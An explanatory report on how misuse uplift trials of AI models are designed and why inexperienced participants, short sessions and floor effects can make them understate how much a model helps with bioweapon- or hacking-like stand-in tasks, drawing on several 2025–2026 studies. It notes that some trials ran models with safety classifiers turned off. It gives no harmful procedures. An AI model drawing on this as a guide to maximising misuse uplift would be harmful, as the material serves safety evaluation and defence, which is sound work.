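# How inexperienced participants and short sessions can lower measured uplift in AI misuse trials

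## What a misuse uplift trial measures

A misuse uplift trial measures how much an AI model improves people's success at tasks that stand in for steps of a harmful project, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The model is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers give one group both the model and the internet (the model arm) and a second group only the internet (the control arm). Uplift is the change in success that access to the model causes.

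AI developers and independent research groups run these trials because cheaper tests don't measure how a model changes what a person can do. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, shows what a model can do by itself. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful output, usually stops once the output appears. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that neither method shows whether a user could do anything with the output, or whether the same user would have done just as well with a search engine. A trial's control arm allows that comparison with a search engine.

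### From recruitment to scoring

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trial in unusual detail. The researchers ran it in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

Researchers can't recruit bioterrorists, so they look for people who resemble them in some relevant way. Hong and colleagues selected for inexperience. They advertised around Boston and accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main laboratory methods the tasks required. They enrolled 153 people, about four fifths of them undergraduates, and paid them by the hour with a bonus for finishing. No one knows how well a paid student stands in for someone who intends to kill. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a set of interviews with people who run uplift studies, Paskov, Wei and colleagues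 (2026) note that stand-ins differ from real adversaries in motives and constraints.

All 153 participants then took a four-hour course in using language models. It covered writing prompts, working with images and documents, and dealing with answers the models made up, but used no examples from the study. After the course, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the model arm and 76 to the control arm. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in everything except access to the models, including traits that nobody measured, such as patience or steady hands.

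In a small trial, chance can still put most of the able participants in one group. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of penetration testing (the authorised probing of computer systems for weak points), sorted 40 participants into matched pairs and then randomised within each pair. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Ten of the novices alternated between working with and without models, so each served as their own comparison.

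It is hard to stop controls from using AI, since search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked every language-model tool they knew of, on the laptops and on the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read forums but not post on them, so that participants could not ask other people for help online. Even so, four of the 76 controls later admitted to occasional AI use. Zhang and colleagues relied more on instructions. They told controls to use Google's plain "Web" results, logged all use of the models on their own platform, and acknowledged that they could not rule out use elsewhere. If the models help at all, controls who use them reduce the measured difference between the groups.

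Researchers also choose which models the model arm can use and which safeguards stay on. Hong and colleagues offered all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that filter dangerous requests. The *Beyond Automation* researchers picked a model partly because it rarely refused authorised security work. Trials like these measure the help available to someone whom the safeguards do not stop.

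The task has to be safe to give to strangers, so it resembles a harmful step without reproducing it. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on such a substitute may poorly predict performance on the harmful step itself. Hong and colleagues set five laboratory tasks that together model a longer virology workflow, and gave participants goals but no instructions for reaching them. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with as many attempts as they liked and no studying at home. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for their longest tasks. The time limit is part of the definition of success, so a participant in the eight-week trial who would have succeeded in week nine counts as a failure.

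Scorers should not know which participants had the models. In the Cambridge trial, participants handed in samples under random codes, two couriers with no part in the assessment collected them, and the assessors received samples from both arms mixed together. Participants knew whether they were using a model, and their expectations may have affected how hard they tried. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Leaving them out could have skewed the comparison if people in the two arms quit for different reasons.

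A trial can measure degrees of success rather than just success or failure. In *Beyond Automation*, researchers split each participant's report into separate security findings and scored each by severity, from one point for information without a demonstrated break-in to five or more for substantial unauthorised access.

### Three ways to state the result

In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each arm, 5 people in the control group and 15 in the group with model access finish the task. Three measures of this effect are common.

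The risk difference is the success rate in the model arm minus the rate in the control arm. Here it is 15% minus 5%, or 10 percentage points, which means ten extra successes per hundred people. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second. It is 3 here, so people with the model succeeded three times as often. (Statisticians use "risk" for the probability of any outcome, good or bad.) The odds ratio divides the odds instead, where odds are successes divided by failures. The odds are 15/85, or about 0.176, in the model arm and 5/95, or about 0.053, in the control arm, so the odds ratio is about 3.35.

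An easier task, which half the controls can finish, shows how far the measures can drift apart:

| Measure | Calculation | 5% against 15% | 50% against 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | model rate − control rate | 10 points | 10 points |
| Risk ratio | model rate ÷ control rate | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Odds ratio | model odds ÷ control odds | 3.35 | 1.5 |

A ten-point gain triples a success rate of 5% but raises a rate of 50% by only a fifth. When the model helps, the odds ratio is also larger than the risk ratio, slightly if success is rare and greatly if it is common. Readers easily confuse the two ratios. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times "more accurate" than controls, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, so the risk ratio is roughly 3.5.

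Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a simple ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. If no control succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a sign that the model has made a new kind of actor capable of the task. In a small trial, this can happen by chance. If the true success rate without a model is 5%, a control arm of ten people will produce no successes about 60% of the time.

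### Two kinds of novice

Researchers in this field usually use "novice" to mean a subject novice, a person with little training in the subject of the task. Such a person may or may not have practice with AI. A model novice has little practice using AI models, but may know the subject well. For example, a retired virologist who has never used a chatbot is a model novice, while a web developer who uses models all day but has never used a pipette is a subject novice.

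Zhang and colleagues defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and some of their participants had already worked in prompt engineering and language model evaluation. Hong and colleagues also screened participants on laboratory experience. Their four-hour course gave everyone some basic skill with models, but skill levels still differed. Over eight weeks, participants in the model arm used anywhere from almost no tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to 1.4 million. Two in five never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious thing to show a model when cells look wrong. Hong and colleagues write that their study may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve.

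Misuse trials have good reason to recruit subject novices, because the fear is that models will let untrained people do what used to take years of training. They have much less reason to recruit people who are new to AI models, since an attacker who has decided to rely on a model has a strong incentive to get good at using it. But a recruitment rule that mentions only biology admits people with whatever AI skill they happen to have, which depends on the year and on where the advertisements ran. A team looking for subject novices can therefore end up with participants who are also new to AI, or with participants who are unusually experienced with it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends describing participants by both subject expertise and "AI literacy", and measuring both before randomisation so that researchers can balance the arms.

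### A model together with its users

A person in the model arm succeeds only if the model can give useful help and the person gets that help, recognises it and acts on it. Getting the best help a model can give is called elicitation, and people differ in how well they do it. Some users break the problem up, supply the details, compare several models and notice when an answer makes no sense, while others type a single vague question and accept the answer without checking it. The trial result averages over these users, so it depends on their skill as well as the model's capability. Vaccaro and colleagues list familiarity with the model and the chance to learn through repeated use among the conditions most likely to raise uplift.

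They also recommend a third condition, in which the model attempts the task with no human user, to get a standalone model score. For tasks done on a computer, comparing this score with the model arm's score shows whether participants got as much out of the model as it could produce alone. Laboratory work rarely allows this comparison because a chatbot cannot handle physical materials.

One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people conflate two questions: how much a model helps a trial's participants today, and how much it could help people who have learned to use it. The second matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model, because the public may spend years getting better at using it afterwards. Good randomisation, tight control of the internet-only arm and blind scoring all help answer the first question, but a trial with all three can still give a poor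 answer to the second.

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a sentence template that keeps the two apart by specifying the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the study period. For the invented trial above, the claim might read: "Among students with no laboratory training and little practice with models, eight hours' access raised success from 5% to 15%, compared with the internet alone." That claim doesn't cover a person with six months' practice. Extending it to such a person requires either a trial of similar people or [an argument about how skill and time change the effect](#).

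### Why an underestimate matters

Uplift results feed into decisions about capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one where a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The matching safeguards include filters on dangerous requests, access controls and continual testing for ways around both. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar "High" threshold. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes it as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background), compared with the tools available in 2021. The wording may change, since Constantin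 (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming.

Both companies define the user by technical background and don't mention skill with AI, so a team that recruits to match their wording will face the problem of unintentionally recruiting people who are inexperienced with AI models.

No trial alone determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show this. Some thresholds also depend on what a model does without a human user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which concerns attacks that need no person guiding each step. Uplift matters more in decisions about biological misuse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for setting misuse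 thresholds by expected harm and names estimates of uplift at each stage as a key missing input.

An overestimate of uplift leads a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, which costs money and frustrates legitimate biologists. An underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too little protection. Vaccaro and colleagues consider underestimates worse, and want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. A larger trial reduces random error but doesn't correct the bias from testing the wrong users. Even with a thousand participants who are new to AI models, a trial gives a precise estimate only for people with similarly little experience. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, therefore marks them on whether they justify their elicitation as thorough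 enough to match the efforts of real attackers.

The hypothesis is that inexperience with models and short sessions both lower measured uplift below what a practised user with months to spare would get from the same model. If so, the gap between the model and control groups should widen when participants have more practice with models or more time. Extra time also helps the control group, however, so it may not widen the gap.

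## How user skill and time limits change the measured effect

Inexperience lowers measured uplift because some people in the model arm get little or no help from the model. A short session lowers it by ending the work before the model's help can change the outcome. The worked examples use arithmetic to show roughly how large each effect can be, including cases where it disappears or changes sign. Their success rates and learning times are illustrative, chosen to keep the calculations simple.

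### Dilution

Suppose 5% of people finish a task with the internet alone, and 35% finish it if they also have a model and use it well. If only 30% of people in the model arm use it well and the rest perform like controls, the arm's completion rate is 0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 5% = 14%. The measured gain is then 9 percentage points and the risk ratio is 2.8, compared with 30 points and 7 for people who use the model well.

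The general formula is:

measured difference = q(p₁ − p₀)

Here q is the share of participants in the model arm who use the model well, p₁ is their success rate, and p₀ is the success rate without a model. The 9-point uplift in the example is right for that mix of people but too low for practised attackers, for whom q is closer to 1.

Medical statisticians see this pattern when patients don't take their pills. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sorts participants into four hidden groups by whether they would take the treatment if assigned to it and whether they would take it if not. The overall effect of assignment is the average of the four groups' effects, weighted by group size, and the effect is zero in the group that would never take the treatment. *Synthetic estimation for the complier average causal effect* (2019) calls the result a "diluted" effect.

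The comparison with pills is imperfect because an untaken pill has no effect, while a model may still help people who use it poorly. If 10% of those users succeed instead of 5%, the measured gain rises from 9 percentage points to 12.5.

People also react to knowing which arm they are in. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (2019) explains that the effect of assignment in placebo-controlled trials lies between zero and the true effect, but cautions that trials without blinding are different. Misuse trials are not blinded. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, controls may get discouraged and stop trying, which exaggerates the effect, or work harder to prove a point, which makes it look smaller.

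Undoing the dilution by dividing 9 points by 0.3 requires knowing q, and nobody has a good measure of it. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests tracking whether participants use the tool, for example on more than 80% of tasks, but someone who asks a vague question on every task would still count as a full user.

In the eight-week Cambridge laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that heavier model use did not clearly predict success at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). Earlier experience with models also did not clearly change the effect of having access to them (P = 0.12). With intervals this wide, the results neither establish nor rule out that inexperience lowered the measured uplift. They suggest that, if skill mattered, the number of words exchanged with a model was a poor measure of it.

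Comparing only the skilled users with the controls is no better, because people who get a lot out of a model may be capable people who would have outperformed the average control without it.

Dividing by the correct q can still give the wrong average gain if people differ in how much they would gain. David McKenzie's World Bank post *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* adds a term to the dilution formula that is positive when the people who would gain most are also the most likely to take up the treatment. Suppose the three in ten skilled users gain 30 points, while the other seven would gain only 10 even after thorough training. Training everyone would then produce an average gain of 16 points, whereas dividing by q implies 30.

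Dilution also makes the effect harder to detect. By McKenzie's rule, the sample a trial needs grows with the inverse square of take-up, so 50% take-up requires four times as many people as full take-up would, and 10% requires a hundred times as many. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, gives a figure of sixteen times for 25% take-up.

For q = 0.3, the rule gives a sample about eleven times as large, but it assumes that the spread of outcomes stays the same. In the example, the spread narrows as the model arm's success rate falls, so the sample needs to be only about seven times as large. A trial would need about 24 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 35%, and about 163 per arm for the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 14%.

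### How success builds up over time

The simplest way to represent a time limit is to assume that everyone still working has the same small chance of success in each hour. With a rate of λ per hour, the chance of finishing by hour T is 1 − e^(−λT). Suppose the rate is 0.02 without an AI model and 0.04 with one, so that people take 50 hours on average alone and 25 with help.

Many projects have several stages, and each has to work before the next can start. For three stages with the same hourly rate, the chance of finishing all of them is 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2), where x = λT. The last column of the table applies this formula to a trial with 77 people in each arm, about the size of the Cambridge trial.

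| Time limit | One stage: without model, with model | Three stages: without model, with model | Expected finishers of three stages, out of 77 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 9.5%, 18.1% | 0.02%, 0.1% | 0.01, 0.09 |
| 50 hours | 63%, 86% | 8%, 32% | 6, 25 |
| 200 hours | 98%, nearly 100% | 76%, 99% | 59, 76 |

On the one-stage task, the difference between the arms grows from 8.6 points at 5 hours to a peak of 25 points at about 35 hours. It then shrinks as the controls catch up, and is less than 2 points by 200 hours.

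The risk ratio starts near 2 and falls as the time limit increases, to 1.4 at 50 hours and 1.02 at 200. *Population attributable fraction*, a paper on estimating deaths, gives the formula behind this pattern and notes that the risk ratio stays close to the ratio of the underlying rates while those rates are low. A short time limit on a short task therefore produces the largest risk ratio, which is also the closest to the true doubling of speed.

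The odds ratio, by contrast, rises with more time, from 2.1 at 5 hours to 3.7 at 50 and about 56 at 200. It is so high at 200 hours because almost no one in the model arm is still failing by then. Researchers running a 200-hour trial could truthfully report either that the model multiplied the odds of success by 56 or that it added 2 percentage points to the success rate.

The three-stage task needs much longer to show a difference. The gap between success rates with and without the model is a tenth of a percentage point at 5 hours, peaks at 44 points after about 104 hours, and falls to half that by 200 hours. The ratio of the two rates is more than 7 at 5 hours, because the model doubles the speed of each stage and the advantages multiply. The short limit therefore makes the model's help on the long task almost impossible to observe, even though the model is no less helpful.

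These results depend on the constant hourly rate, which has some support from research on computer break-ins. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) analysed experiments in which people attacked a computer system. It proposed that attackers pass through a learning phase with few breaches, a standard phase in which breaches come much faster, and an innovative phase in which they become rare again. During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed the exponential pattern that a constant rate produces. However, the experiments long predate chatbots, and the slow final phase suggests that a constant rate would overstate how quickly people finish the hardest parts.

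The model also assumes that people lose only time when an attempt fails. Hong and colleagues came close to meeting this assumption by allowing unlimited attempts. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord instead describes AI systems working alone on tasks with many steps, where failing any step can end the attempt. Extra hours help much less if people get only one try.

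Multiplying results from short subtasks to predict success on a whole project also assumes that each stage is as easy inside a long project as it is alone. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested a version of this assumption on two openly available AI models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' accuracy on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. People may behave differently, but the result is a reason for caution about such predictions.

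### The floor effect

With a five-hour limit on the three-stage task, there is about a 90% chance that nobody in either arm finishes. The trial would then report 0 out of 77 in both arms, which is the likely result whether the model doubles people's speed or has no effect. This is a floor effect, where the task is so hard for the time allowed that a real difference doesn't show up in the results.

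A small number of successes makes a risk ratio imprecise, because its precision depends mainly on how many people succeed and much less on how many take part. If 5 of 77 controls and 10 of 77 people with a model succeed, the risk ratio is 2, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.6. Those results are compatible with a model that makes people somewhat less likely to succeed or more than five times as likely. If a trial of the same size and about the same cost has 25 and 50 successes instead, the ratio is still 2, but the interval narrows to about 1.4 to 2.9.

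When almost no one in either arm finishes the task, recruiting more people is a poor solution. To have an 80% chance of detecting the model's effect on the three-stage task, a trial needs about 40 people per arm with a 50-hour limit, but roughly 10,000 per arm with a 5-hour limit.

Long trials can also have floor effects, with too few successes to measure uplift precisely. Hong and colleagues gave participants 156 hours of laboratory time and planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them on the core sequence of tasks. Forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were 6.6% without models (five people) and 5.2% with them (four people). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

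The researchers calculated after the trial that a true odds ratio of 2 would have had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result. At the control group's success rate of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 means a rise to about 12%. An odds ratio of 3, which means a rise to about 17%, would have had a 73% chance. The trial would therefore probably have detected a large benefit, but it could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success.

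Scoring the stages separately recovers some of the lost information. In the three-stage example, about 7 controls and 14 people with a model would complete the first stage within 5 hours, even though almost nobody completes all three. Several practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended measuring subtasks for this reason. Hong and colleagues did so and found that more people in the model arm than in the control arm reached 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

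Early progress can also overstate how much a model helps. Suppose a model doubles people's speed on the first of three stages and gives no help with the other two. After 50 hours, the gap between people with and without the model is 23 points on the first stage but only 5 points on the whole task. If the model had helped at every stage, the gaps would be 23 and 24 points. This could easily happen in laboratory work if models are good at explaining how to begin but less good at helping with hands-on work.

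### When people learn during the trial

So far, skill and time have acted separately. They interact if people need part of the session to learn how to use the model.

In the one-stage task, people with a model might work only as fast as controls for the first 3 hours, while they learn what to ask and which answers to trust, and twice as fast after that. The gap between the groups at 5 hours would then be 3.5 points, less than half the 8.6 points expected if their rate had doubled from the start. At 50 hours it would shrink only from 23 points to 22, because 3 slow hours are a small part of a project that long.

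The result depends on how long learning takes and on whether people make progress in the meantime:

| Time needed to learn the model | Gap at 5 hours | Gap at 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 points | 23.3 points |
| 3 hours, working at the controls' speed | 3.5 points | 22.4 points |
| 3 hours, with no progress on the task | −1.8 points | 21.5 points |
| 40 hours, working at the controls' speed | 0 points | 6.7 points |

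If people make no progress while they learn to use the model, the model arm is still behind at 5 hours and catches up only at hour 6. A short trial would then show that the model made people perform worse, even though it doubles their speed once they have learned to use it.

The 40-hour case shows that a trial can be long by ordinary standards and still too short for participants to learn. One interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete newcomers would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning. If learning takes that long, even an eight-week trial mostly measures how beginners perform.

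More time removes dilution only if participants use it to learn. Suppose three in ten participants are skilled from the start and the rest need 3 hours to learn. The measured gap is about 5 points at 5 hours and 22.7 points at 50 hours, which is almost the full effect. If the rest never learn, the gap at 50 hours is only 7 points. In some trials, therefore, either a longer session or better preparation can remove the dilution, while in others only better preparation can.

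Zhao's work shows why a week-to-week rise in the success rate is an unreliable test of learning. When a group mixes fast and slow participants, the fast ones finish first, so the average rate among those left falls even if no individual's rate changes. If three in ten people succeed at a rate of 0.04 per hour and the rest at 0.02, the average falls from 0.026 at the start to 0.023 after 50 hours. Learning could push the average back up, and the two effects together might make it look flat.

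Zhao separates them for AI systems by running the same task repeatedly. This works badly with people, who remember the task.

### Users who follow wrong advice

People who use a model badly may do worse than controls, although the dilution formula assumes they do equally well. In the Cambridge trial, models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than controls did, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or decide what to ask next.

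If misled users succeed at a rate pₘ, lower than p₀, the formula needs another term:

measured difference = q(p₁ − p₀) − (1 − q)(p₀ − pₘ)

In a hypothetical trial, half the control group completes a task. In the group with access to a model, 30% of participants use it well and succeed 80% of the time, while bad advice lowers the success rate of the other 70% to 30%. The group's overall success rate is 45%, so the measured effect is negative even though skilled users gain 30 points.

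Bad advice can lower the success rate much less on a hard task. If 5% of the control group succeeds, misleading users can lower their success rate by at most 5 points. In the example that opened this section, the model arm would still be 5.5 points ahead even if every unskilled user failed. Bad advice is therefore most likely to reverse the result on tasks that people can often do without a model.

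The benefit of extra time depends on whether participants find out that the advice was wrong. Some laboratory results in the Cambridge trial came back within a day, so participants could see that a plan had failed and try another. A five-hour session would have ended before those results arrived.

If misled users never discover the error, more time can put the model arm further behind. Suppose they work at half the controls' speed throughout the trial, while skilled users, again three in ten, work at double the controls' speed. The model arm is then less than 1 point behind at 5 hours and almost 10 points behind at 50. The loss would be smaller if misled users gave up on the model and went back to searching. The World Bank post describes a similar effect in job training and lending, where a programme can show a clearer benefit when the people it would hurt don't take part.

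### When a short trial overstates uplift

An attacker with months to spare could finish some tasks without help. For these tasks, a short trial can overstate how much a model improves the attacker's chance of success.

A 5-hour trial of newcomers, who need 3 hours to learn the model, can overstate or understate the gap for practised users with 200 hours. On the one-stage task, the gap is 3.5 points in the trial and 1.8 for practised users, so the trial overstates it despite its inexperienced participants and short session. On the three-stage task, the trial understates the gap, which is 0.03 points in the trial and 22 for practised users.

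Whether a time limit hides or exaggerates uplift depends heavily on how long the task takes compared with the time available in the trial and to an attacker. Making a biological weapon has many stages and takes far longer than an afternoon, so a short limit is more likely to hide uplift on the whole project than to exaggerate it. Answering a single troubleshooting question is closer to the one-stage case.

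A success rate at 200 hours also doesn't measure how much time a model saves. On the one-stage task, nearly everyone in both arms finishes by then, but those with a model take half as long on average. Measuring time to success can show this benefit, as it did in the Cambridge trial, where the model arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

Controls catch up completely only if all of them would eventually succeed. *Epidemiological Methods*, a paper on how time enters medical studies, gives an example in which not everyone develops the disease being studied. Two groups develop it at different speeds and level off at 50% and 30%. Their curves cross along the way, so which group appears to be at greater risk depends on the follow-up time chosen.

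Something similar could happen in a misuse trial. If half the control group could never finish the one-stage task without a model, the gap at 200 hours would be about 51 points instead of 2, and giving participants more time would not close it.

The computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues partly tests whether short sessions lower measured uplift, because participants recorded their best answer at regular intervals. The shortest tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions, had a limit of 1.5 hours, and the longest was a virology design problem. On most sets of tasks, scores in the model arm rose over the session while the controls' scores barely changed, so stopping earlier would usually have produced a smaller gap. One control participant wrote that the available sources were far too complex to understand, a problem that more hours of searching might not have solved. The study can't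 show whether controls would have made progress over weeks.

The long virology problem was the exception. Participants with models scored 0.534 on average and controls 0.582, a difference that could be due to chance, and the model group's scores fell slightly over time. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, which a model might otherwise have helped people find. If they are right, a longer time limit would have done little to reveal uplift on that task.

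## Novices who score below the model they are using

Zhang and colleagues also gave their biology questions to the models with no human user. On most sets of questions, the best model alone scored higher than novices who could consult several models. Participants in a misuse trial can therefore get much less from models than the models can provide. It is less clear how much of this shortfall comes from inexperience.

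### Two experiments in one study

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran the study with academic partners and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. The paper appeared in February 2026 and combines two experiments.

One group, which the researchers call the non-STEM group, had ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, psychology or film. Over two months, they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other group had 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some Python experience, who worked on longer coding problems. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 47 people to one condition, and most did a single problem.

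The tasks came from eight benchmark suites. Four allowed 1.5 hours per question: the Virology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, allowed 4 hours, and World Class Biology allowed 6. The programmers had up to 5 hours for each of three problems from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, or 13 hours for a virology design problem that began with two hours of reading.

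People in the model arm could switch between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others, and compare their answers. These models date from 2025 and are much less capable than current ones.

### How large the uplift was

The overall odds ratio is 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. For controls at 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%. Like the paper, the commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) misreads the odds ratio, describing the result as "roughly 4x more accurate".

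The slip matters little here because correct answers were rare. If controls had answered half the questions correctly, the same odds ratio would have meant a rise from 50% to 81%, or only 1.6 times as many correct answers.

The effect varied widely between suites. Average scores rose from 0.104 to 0.413 on the Human Pathogen test, from 0.051 to 0.277 on the Virology test, and from 0.167 to 0.778 on one of the three shorter coding problems. On another of those problems, everyone in both groups scored zero, a floor effect that persisted even with five hours and several models.

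Novices with models also outscored biology experts on three of the four suites that had expert scores. The experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. Some of the novices' advantage may therefore come from the extra time.

### Novices against the models alone

Zhang and colleagues give these average scores for four of the suites:

| Suite | Novices with models | Models alone |
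|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.107 (average model), 0.211 (best model) |

A participant who pasted each molecular biology question into a strong model and copied out the answer would have scored about 0.49, nearly twice what participants actually scored. They may have scored lower because they picked a weaker model, left out part of the question or overruled a correct answer.

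Each question in this suite listed several statements and asked for all the true ones, so a participant who changed even one selection in a right answer made it wrong.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because the researchers and the participants prompted the models differently. The researchers tested the models with software that sent each multiple-choice question in a fixed format, whereas participants typed whatever they liked into a chat window. One participant noticed that a model's answer changed depending on whether the prompt included the answer choices.

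The average model is a fairer standard for participants than the best model, because they had to choose without knowing which model would do best, whereas the researchers could identify it after seeing the scores. On the Human Pathogen test, participants matched the average model.

On Humanity's Last Exam, people with models beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues think back-and-forth with a model is particularly useful on open-ended questions. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. A few participants found questions from this exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The suite also had only 18 questions, with one participant listed for each. Five correct answers would give a score of 0.278, and four would give 0.222, barely above the best model's score.

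In principle, a person can beat the model's standalone score by checking doubtful answers against a second model or a web search. The score is therefore better understood as a level that a competent user should be able to reach than as an upper limit.

### Where the help is lost

Experiments in medicine have found the same gap with many more people. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of an illness and asked which conditions might be involved and what care to seek. Working alone, the three models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, most of whom used search engines or health websites, had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

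In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users had not described all the symptoms. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 opened with incomplete information, and the user added more later in only 7 of those. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

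Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model that played a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with 94.9% for models that received the whole description at once. Some of the loss therefore comes from passing information through a conversation, and would not disappear if people became more used to chatbots.

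The models in that experiment date from 2024, and its participants were members of the public, but the gap remains with a stronger model and more expert users. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 American physicians write management plans for difficult cases, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The plans written with GPT-5.4 were better, but they still scored below those of leading models working alone.

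The physicians who used the model exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and often left out its good recommendations. If they had included every recommendation it gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's own answers. Some physicians with access never used the model, which diluted the measured effect of access.

An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues produced a starker version of this result. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts or stuck to their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

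### When people beat the model

A person working with an AI system can do better or worse than the system alone. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and better than either alone when the person was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combinations scored on average 0.64 standard deviations above people alone and 0.23 below the better of the two.

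That pattern fits misuse trials, where the novice usually knows much less than the model, but it has exceptions. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model made more accurate diagnoses than the model alone or unaided students. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made inventory decisions with a language model's advice did about 10% better than the best result without collaboration.

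Analyses of the same dataset can differ on whether people using a model score below the model alone. In *ChatBench* (2025), people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with a model. On the maths questions, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 people in that dataset and pooled maths with physics and moral reasoning. Across the three subjects, people averaged 55.5% without help, but with GPT-4o they beat the model's own score of 71%.

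One explanation is that people add more on moral reasoning or physics than on maths. How researchers prompt the standalone model may also matter. *ChatBench* tested it once with freely written answers and once with answers limited to a single letter. Researchers who report a gap between users and the model need to specify which kind of standalone score they used.

### Trusting the model too little or too much

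Users under-rely on a model when they reject its correct answers and over-rely on it when they accept its wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites studies showing that some people hesitate to accept predictions from a system much more accurate than they are, while others follow AI advice that contradicts clear evidence.

Zhang and colleagues suspect under-reliance in their own study. They report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, though they give no figure for the strength of the link. Participants did not simply copy. According to the paper, 83% of those with models tried to verify an answer at least once, and 52% expressed doubt about which model to believe. (The percentages fit a total of 77, more than the 57 people in the study, so some people probably count more than once.)

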